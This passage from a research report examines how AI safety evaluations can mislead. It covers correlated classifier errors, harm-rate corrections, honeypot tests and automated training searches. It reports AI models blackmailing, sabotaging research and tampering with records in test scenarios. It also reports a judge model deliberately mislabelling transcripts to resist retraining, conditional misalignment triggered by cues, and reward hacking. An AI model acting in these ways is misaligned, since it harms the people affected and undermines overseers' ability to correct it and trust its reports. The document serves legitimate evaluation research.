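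After a version update, the developer repeats the second and third stages and checks that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule. If the developer switches to a different judge, they must repeat all four stages.

When Jev went from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 labelled items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and confident misses fell from 30 to 29. Some of the disagreement may not come from the update, because Tang and Zheng cite tests in which up to 1.3% of Jev's decisions changed when researchers ran the same version twice.

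Choosing a new threshold after every update would add selection noise. On the 100 labelled items used to set the threshold, the rule would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two items. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the old threshold as long as it meets the rule.

The training stage costs more to repeat. Each run took about six hours on one H200 graphics processor, plus roughly $2 in fees for Jev when its probability was the reward. The criteria for passing that stage also need testing on new runs. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on this study's results, so they can't say how often the criteria would accept a bad reward or reject a good one.

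## How far a second classifier can be trusted

A classifier kept out of filtering and training can still miss the same harmful outputs as the scorer used for selection. If it does, it will also show a safety improvement that isn't real.

### Where shared errors come from

Two classifiers can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same texts or human labels, because they started from the same base model, or because one company built both the same way. Training them on separate examples removes only some of these causes. For instance, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, but both models still learned from the same crowdworkers.

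Two classifiers that follow the same written definition of harm will both pass any harmful response it leaves out. But if their definitions differ, they can disagree without either being wrong. Jev's question was whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm, while Qwen3Guard has a separate label for content whose harmfulness depends on context. A developer who wants to find a scorer's mistakes should therefore keep the definition fixed and vary everything else. Testing the definition itself requires a second definition and people to decide which is better.

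Outsiders often can't tell what two models have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. Measuring how much two models' errors overlap is safer than inferring it from the names of their developers.

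### How much the errors overlap

Suppose two classifiers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all harmful outputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge whether statements are true, but the algebra is the same for harmful outputs. If one classifier misses 10% of harmful outputs and another misses 5%, then 0.5% of them get past both when the misses are independent. If the first classifier also misses everything the second one misses, 5% get past both. Each classifier's accuracy is the same in both cases.

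Before training any chat models, Lee and colleagues tested two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, on the 267 harmful responses they had used to test Jev. Jev confidently missed 30 of them, Llama-Guard-3 missed 29 and WildGuard missed 33. If the errors were independent, each open classifier would have shared three or four of Jev's misses. Llama-Guard-3 shared 15 and WildGuard shared 16, so the correlation with Jev's errors was about 0.45 for each. WildGuard's developers built the test set, but this gave it no advantage.

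Larger models did no better on the responses that people had labelled. Jev had confidently passed ten responses whose final label from the raters was harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them, the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol could recognise harm in other responses, though, and caught eight of the nine harmful ones that Jev had been unsure about.

Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. None of the ten responses was labeled harmful by both raters, so the judges may have agreed with the more lenient rater. The same caution applies to every overlap measured against human labels, because when a label is wrong, the classifiers that got the item right all appear to have failed together.

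Judges' errors also overlap in tasks unrelated to safety. Rao compared Jev with three language-model judges that graded essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against rubrics. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. This happened even though Jev writes no text and the other judges reason before answering. More reasoning effort and more expensive models didn't change the result. Some of the overlap may come from the rubrics. On most of the graded scales, all four judges gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

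In the multiple-choice data, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They had nine judges grade 39 models, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A stronger held-out classifier may therefore be more accurate but less independent.

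Choosing a model from another family may do little to reduce the errors that two classifiers share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using small classifiers called probes that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others.

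We can apply those correlations to the filter example from the first section, where each classifier misses 20% of harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, the second classifier catches 80% of the harmful outputs that the first misses. At a correlation of 0.26 it catches 59%, and at 0.36 it catches 51%.

Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

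k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is 2.2 for these nine. With unlimited judges of the same kind it would only reach 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of that accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. The best single judge was about as accurate as the whole panel.

Some errors that two models share can be found without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models accept both sentences, they must share an error. The check misses the shared error when both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors is only weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

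### Optimisation can find the overlap

All these overlaps were measured on outputs that nobody had optimised against either judge. Training may make things worse, because it selects for whatever the first judge overrates, and some of that will also fool the second. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against one judge also got undeservedly high scores on a public benchmark that used a different judge. The benchmark's judge had no part in the training, but it came from OpenAI, as did the model whose verdicts the training judge had learned from. A less closely related judge might have done better.

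### Correcting the reported rate

If a classifier's error rates are known, its reported harm rate can be corrected. The classifier flags harmful outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and harmless ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. If the true harm rate is θ, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

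Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the filter example, the independent second classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 6.7% of the filtered outputs. The formula gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2.3%, which is the true rate.

That works because the second classifier still catches 80% of the harmful outputs that remain after filtering. The table shows what the same formula gives if the classifier behaves differently on the filtered outputs. The true rate is 2.3% in every row.

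| Surviving harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 5% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 of 20 | 5% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 0 of 20 | 5% | 4.9% | −0.2% |
| 16 of 20 | 4% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

If the second classifier catches only half of the surviving harm, the corrected rate is too low by nearly a point. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 would produce roughly that catch rate. In the last row, a change of one point in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by more than 40 to 1.

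The divisor is 0.75 here, but for a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% it is 0.2, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the numerator by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing one set of measured error rates for several models can then produce severe bias.

### Error rates change after selection

A filter lowers the share of outputs that are harmful, from 10% to 2.3% in the example. This change alone does not damage the correction. In simulations for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average bias of the corrected rate stayed below 0.7 points when only the share of positive cases changed.

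The filter also changes which kinds of harmful output remain. It has removed the 80 harmful outputs that were easy for it to recognise, and the remaining 20 all have some feature that caused it to miss them. If the second classifier has similar weaknesses, its sensitivity on those 20 will be lower than on the original 100. The filter has also removed the harmless outputs that looked most harmful, so the second classifier may raise fewer false alarms than before. Both changes push the corrected rate down, which makes the filtered system look safer than it is.

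Training has the same effect, except that the model can also begin to write new kinds of text. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that when the correction for one AI agent's work used a judge's error rates on a different agent's work, the average error in comparisons between agents rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In 58.3% of the comparisons, applying no correction would have been better. The judge's error rates really did differ between agents, so the problem wasn't just noise. A model before and after safety training may differ at least as much as two agents do.

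### Tests with a few human labels

The natural remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on a small set of human-labelled outputs from the final system. These rates are themselves uncertain, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, take this into account in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit:

1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labelled set.
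2. Work out what share of outputs the judge would flag if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Lower that share to allow for chance, both in the judge's verdicts and in the two estimated error rates.
4. Let the judge rate a much larger set of outputs, and certify the model only if it flags less than the lowered share.

Suppose the limit on harmful outputs is 5%. People label 1,000 outputs and find 50 harmful, the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are 80% and 95%, and the judge then rates 10,000 more outputs. At a true rate of 5%, the judge would flag 8.75% of outputs. To keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model at 5%, the test passes a model only if the judge flags less than about 7.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of 3.3%. A model with a true rate of 4% would therefore probably fail, even though it is within the limit. If the developer knew the judge's error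 rates exactly, a model at 4.4% would have an even chance of passing.

In this example the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A conventional test on the 1,000 human labels alone certifies a model when the measured rate is below 3.9%. The judge's false alarms are as common as the harm, so the uncertainty about them outweighs the benefit of 10,000 extra verdicts. For more common failures, the judge helps. With a limit of 25% and only 100 human labels, the threshold is 18.9% with the judge and 17.9% without it. Feng and colleagues derive exactly when a judge is worth using. They acknowledge that prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that doesn't model the judge's error rates, often has a better chance of certifying a safe model. They prefer their own test because it shows how the judge fails.

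*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, which it restricts to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This restriction prevents a few unusual labels from producing an absurd estimate. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Splitting the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method introduces some bias if the true error rates lie outside the permitted range.

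Both methods assume that the human-labelled and judge-labelled outputs are random samples from the same source. Selection breaks this assumption if the human labels were collected before the filtering or training. Suppose the limit is again 5% and the final model's true harm rate is 6%, but the judge now catches only a quarter of the harm. It would flag about 6.2% of outputs, well under the 7.5% threshold, so the unsafe model would usually pass. A permitted range based on old labels has the same weakness. If it restricts sensitivity to between 75% and 85%, more judge data cannot bring the estimate down to 25%. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence could help, since a blind spot like Jev's lies among the confident passes, but only if people label enough of those.

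A developer who compares several checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest corrected rate is again selecting on noise. Dividing by 0.75 in the correction also makes that noise a third larger.

### A gain that three other classifiers confirmed

Rescoring can also support a result. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make image generators produce fewer hateful images. One version only rewrites the user's prompt. The full version also checks the image when it is nearly finished and redoes part of it if necessary. The main toxicity scores came from LlavaGuard, a classifier that the method doesn't use. Three other classifiers then rescored the same images, so differences between the rows below can only come from the scorers.

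| Scored by | No intervention | SAFREE | SLD | TIDIER, prompt only | TIDIER, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| MHSC | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Q16 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The full method has the lowest score in every row. The rank correlation with LlavaGuard is between 0.90 and 0.975, and the rankings differ only on SAFREE and SLD, two earlier methods that swap places under two of the other classifiers and tie under the third. The absolute scores differ by a factor of two, so none of these rows shows how many images a person would call hateful. The proportional reduction varies much less: it is 64% according to LlavaGuard and 59% according to each of the other three.

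This was an easier test than the ones in the previous section. TIDIER involves no training, so nothing had pushed the image generator towards LlavaGuard's mistakes. MHSC and Q16 are also not fully independent of TIDIER, because both are built on CLIP, the model linking images and text that TIDIER uses to detect harmful content. But OpenAI's service gives the same 59%, so a shared weakness in CLIP is unlikely to explain the result.

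### What human labels add

Human labelers can find harm in the final outputs that every classifier misses, but their labels are expensive, so it matters which outputs they read. In the experiments for *Causal Judge Evaluation*, high-quality reference labels cost about 16 times as much as judge scores.

Having people read only the outputs that the second classifier flags takes little work and shows how many of the flags are false alarms, but it can't find harmful outputs that both classifiers miss. In the filter example, suppose the second classifier catches 10 of the 20 surviving harmful outputs. It flags about 53 outputs and passes 822, including the other 10 harmful ones. A developer could have people read all 53 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the rest. They would find the 10 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and typically three or four in the random sample, which corresponds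 to about 10 in the full 822. This gives the correct rate of 2.3%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, from 353 labels instead of 875. It also requires no assumption about the second classifier's sensitivity after selection.

The calculation treats the human labels as correct, but people disagree. In six of the rubric-grading datasets that Rao used, a single rater matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51% to 73% of the time. Averaging over several people helps more than averaging over several models, because people's errors overlap less. On the task where nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, Kohli estimated that the human annotators were equivalent to 5.8.

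Adding raters can't settle a disagreement about what counts as harm. In the sample from Lee and colleagues, labelling more responses would not close the gap between the figure that counts a response as harmful when either rater says so and the figure that requires both to agree. The raters need clearer instructions about borderline cases to close that gap, and until they have them, the developer should report both figures.

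## Training Claude on cases that resemble the blackmail test

Human raters can correct a classifier's verdicts, but they only see outputs from the situations a developer chose to test. A model may really have become safer, but only in those situations. Researchers at Anthropic found a clear case of this when they trained their language model, Claude, on close imitations of a safety test and then measured its behaviour in other situations.

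### The test

The blackmail test places a model in a fictional ethical dilemma, where it works as an agent with tools such as email and a goal set by its system prompt. In one version, the goal is to serve American interests. The model reads in company emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair, or it can let the wipe go ahead. Two related tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they offer the model a harmful way to reach its goal.

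Anthropic published the blackmail test in 2025, and models from several companies, including Claude 4, failed it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were pretrained before the test was published, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it.

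They blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in a situation this training did not cover, the model falls back on what it learned from its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI, and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. This explanation fits well with the finding that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

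### Ten thousand clean examples

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypot tests. They then used a language-model judge to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these lowered its average misconduct rate across the three tests from 22% to 15%.

The judge detected no misconduct in the training data, yet the trained model still misbehaved about two thirds as often as before. Filtering with a preference model, also called a reward model, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the preference model's scores were a poor guide to how an agent should behave in such situations.

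The filter selected responses by what the assistant did, regardless of its reasons. In one transcript that passed, an assistant at a boat-repair service could have sabotaged a rival AI system. It refused, but it spent most of its reasoning on its own goals and the rival's safety record. To get better reasons, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt while generating responses, then removed it before training. The most effective instruction was to oppose deception and argue openly against rules the model found unjust, while leaving the final decision to people. Training on those responses cut the misconduct rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data of the same kind cut it to about 1%.

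Part of the drop from 15% to 3% could be a winner's curse, since the 3% comes from the best of eight instructions. But if all eight were equally good and each measured rate had a standard error of 2 points, the lowest measured rate would be only about 3 points too low, far less than the 12-point drop.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues then tried data that looks very different from the test. In these conversations, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks Claude for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a number and asks what caused an earlier incident in which an automated defence cut off 47,000 customers. Nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and it has no tools to misuse.

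Claude wrote both the questions and the answers. In the last step, it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, filtered by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
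| Near-copies with ethical reasons, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well on the honeypots as training on the best near-copies, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model's written reasoning also changed. Models that choose blackmail often call it an ethical grey area and go ahead because the stakes are high. After the advice training, the model listed five options in the Kyle scenario, rejected blackmail as coercion to preserve itself, and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision.

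Training on near-copies produced an apparent gain of up to 21 points on the honeypots, but it did not reduce misalignment on an automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on the audit, even though its training set was by far the smallest.

Anthropic had also trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which never trained on near-copies. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic changed many other things between those models, including the reinforcement learning rewards.

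### Why new test items would not reveal the problem

Little of the gain from near-copies is a winner's curse, so new blackmail scenarios and careful human raters would both confirm it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of all the dilemmas it meets at work, and one dilemma in twenty resembles the test. Training lowers the rate to 1% for those and leaves the rest alone. The overall rate is then

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 22% = 21%.

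The test shows a fall of 21 points, but the model's conduct at work has improved by only one. Shrinking the measured gain toward zero doesn't correct for this gap, because the amount of shrinkage depends on the noise in the scores, and here there is almost none.

What limits the evidence is the number of different situations. If the effect of training varies between kinds of situation with a standard deviation of τ, and a developer tests k kinds with n items each, the standard error of the average effect is

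√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on a single item. More items per situation reduce only the second term. With three kinds of situation and a τ of 10 points, the standard error never falls below 5.8 points, however many items the developer writes. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the three kinds are a random sample. A developer who trains on imitations of the same three has picked the situations where the effect is likely to be largest.

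Training on near-copies of the blackmail test also makes the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure, so a high blackmail rate was a useful warning before the training. The training removes the symptom but may leave the broader failure, which the test would then miss. They call this kind of training risky for that reason, though they consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak.

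With the advice data, the honeypots are held out of training, but their scores still influenced selection. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets and used the honeypot scores to decide which worked, much as the AI agents in the next section choose among training methods. This probably matters little when rates are as far apart as 1% and 19%, but it could matter a lot for small differences between variants.

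### Other explanations for the audit result

The advice data differs from the near-copies in both its setting and its answers, which Claude rewrote with the constitution in view. The rewriting clearly matters, because without it the advice data barely helped even on the honeypots. Near-copies with equally careful rewriting might have done well on the audit too. If so, a developer should worry less about how closely the training data resembles the test and more about the quality of the answers. However, the near-copies already included ethical reasons, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

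The audit result suggests that the near-copies taught the model something narrower than behaving well whenever it suspects a test. Training on tens of thousands of artificial dilemmas seems well suited to teaching a model to recognise them, and the audit is artificial too. A model that had learned to behave well in any suspected test should therefore have improved on the audit, unless the audit was much harder to recognise as a test.

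Recognition is harder to rule out for the advice data, because both measurements are simulations and both improved. Researchers can check by suppressing the internal activity that represents a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If blackmail then returns, recognition explained part of the gain. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have studied this suspicion in Sonnet 4.5, which had the near-zero blackmail rate. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses their study as its first example of useful work on a model's internals.

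Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave each model a fictional research project that it had already objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. It said that the scenario might be a test in 12 runs, and sabotaged the project in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether recognising the test had any effect, and a model can suspect a test without saying so.

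Anthropic wrote the audit as well as the training data and the honeypots, and language models do much of the grading in audits of this kind. Lynch and colleagues found a reason to be careful about grading by models. They gave Claude models 18 transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model in the transcript had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train such behaviour away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt said this about transcripts labelled compliant instead, it gave the wrong label in 16.7%. In some of its reasoning, it acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect the behaviour.

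Lynch and colleagues picked transcripts about values that Claude tends to defend, so ordinary audits should be less affected. A stricter definition of compliance also cut the wrong labels to 6.7%, although Mythos Preview then mostly gave no valid label. Still, a Claude judge might favour a model that learned from answers Claude had rewritten, just as the judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. This could inflate the advice-trained model's audit score, but it is less likely to affect the blackmail rate, since a threat is easy to identify.

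Self-interest is a poor explanation for the other half of the result, because the audit made Anthropic's decision to train two of its released models on near-copies of the blackmail test look bad. An outside group with its own scenarios and a judge from another company could settle more of these questions than further audits by Anthropic.

### How far the broader training reaches

Other results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that alignment training can carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of this text targeted the honeypots. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmlessness training also made the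 honeypot scores improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools. This fits the idea that the original training had been too narrow.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Fine-tuning examples of good behaviour therefore don't by themselves determine what a model will do in cases the examples don't cover.

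Anthropic has used these broader methods for every released model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail test and related tests. Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety in other situations, and new scenarios from Lynch and colleagues support that. In one, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to alter records that would reveal a suspicious $35,000 payment. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 1, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. Several models from other companies did so in at least 13 runs.

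Here selection makes the models look worse. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and adjusted this one mainly using Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With 20 runs per model, the result doesn't depend on a single striking transcript, but the scenario was still chosen because it caused failures. The rates show that models still fail outside the old tests, but not how often they fail in ordinary work.

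By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was fairly pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice data is compatible with this, because it shows only that one method did better than the alternatives on one older audit. The team's new priorities include learning to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, so that developers don't have to wait for the finished model to misbehave.

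### A data filter that improved a multiple-choice test

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects from the data alone. They built a system that takes a dataset and estimates how likely fine-tuning on it is to make a model deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. They then used its forecasts to help a classifier select training examples to remove.

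The forecasting system had learned from multiple-choice results. For each kind of misconduct, a model answered 200 questions, each with one misaligned option. In one question about sycophancy, for example, someone plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four replies applauds the idea. Because the filter was built to predict these answers, the multiple-choice results serve as the selecting score, and a behavioural audit serves as the held-out measurement.

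The filter removed 244 of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chats. Chen and colleagues also deleted 244 at random to test whether the choice of conversations mattered. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
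| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter beat no filtering on all three models, but on GPT-4.1, deleting conversations at random worked better than the filter. A second, independent selection by the filter gave the same ranking. On Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the harm. It is hard to see why deleting a random quarter of the data would do that, so the results may depend heavily on chance in the choice of conversations or in the training run.

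The control was useful because an earlier comparison couldn't separate the effect of choosing the right conversations to delete from the effect of deleting fewer. Deleting half of the data at random had done worse than the filter on every model, but it had also removed about twice as many conversations.

In the behavioural audit, GPT-5.5 held conversations of up to 30 turns with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning its behaviour was from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, the average rating was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The filtered version did no better in shorter audits of 10 turns. Chen and colleagues claim no behavioural advantage for filtering over using the unfiltered data.

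This does not show that a large gain disappeared, because the filter had improved GPT-4.1's multiple-choice result by only 0.11 points. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, the models became more misaligned, and the filter reduced that increase by 26% on one model and 59% on another, again on the multiple-choice test. A behavioural audit of those models would give better evidence of whether such gains carry over beyond that test.

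### Fixes that fail when the old context returns

A model can also look safe except on prompts that resemble its harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a known problem in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They tested three common fixes, and each seemed to work on the standard questions.

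One fix is to dilute the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but the prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned to do harm. The misalignment rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the training data and 25.0% with 90%.

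The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained something poisonous. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Training on good conversations after the bad data worked much better. After 10,000 good conversations, the rate with the Python cue was 0.41%. That is about ten times the rate without the cue, but a developer might reasonably accept it if the possible harm were mild.

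The third fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. The aim is for the model to behave well once the instruction is removed. It mostly did, but Dubiński and colleagues found that other harmless system prompts, including one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own responses or when the training examples included written reasoning.

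These experiments used small, artificial datasets, and all three fixes reduced misbehaviour overall. But Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic case from Anthropic, in which a model had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chats removed its misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

When a developer trains on near-copies of the blackmail test, any test unlike them is a useful check. Leftover harmful data is harder to detect, because the test that reveals it is one that resembles the data. A developer who doesn't know that the training set contained poisoned fish recipes has little reason to ask the model about a fishing trip.

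## Training methods that AI agents selected on safety benchmarks

Kutasov and colleagues chose between training datasets themselves. AI agents can run a much larger search of this kind, which allows a larger winner's curse. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose about 1,600 training methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, and kept the methods with the best benchmark scores.

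### The search

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks for that failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting scores but never saw the test items. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or answers from a larger model.

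The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed:

closed share = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent therefore can't get a high score from a large gain on one benchmark alone, but the score is very sensitive to the weakest result. The best sycophancy method closed 26% of the gap overall, with 67.7% on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, which implies about 8% on the third. On a 200-item test with a starting score of 50%, about six more wrong answers would reduce that 8% to 2% and the overall figure to 17%.

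Each method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. A method failed a test only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the original model's, so it could pass despite a drop of around 11 points. Instruction-following got worse with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was significant, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that the methods preserved general capability. The revised version says that they "largely" did.

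### Gains on the visible and held-out benchmarks

The table gives the gains on the visible benchmarks, taken from the charts in the earlier version. Prompt injection means following an instruction hidden in a document or tool output, and reward hacking means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Chen and colleagues repeated the training on a larger model, and the last column compares its size with that of the original model.

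| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed, visible benchmarks | What differs in the held-out benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Subject matter | 2× |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | Subject matter | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 149 | 79% | Subject matter and format | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | Subject matter | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | Subject matter and format | 2× |
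| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Scenarios only | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | Scenarios only | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Subject matter | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | Subject matter | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 216 | 26% | Subject matter | 2× |

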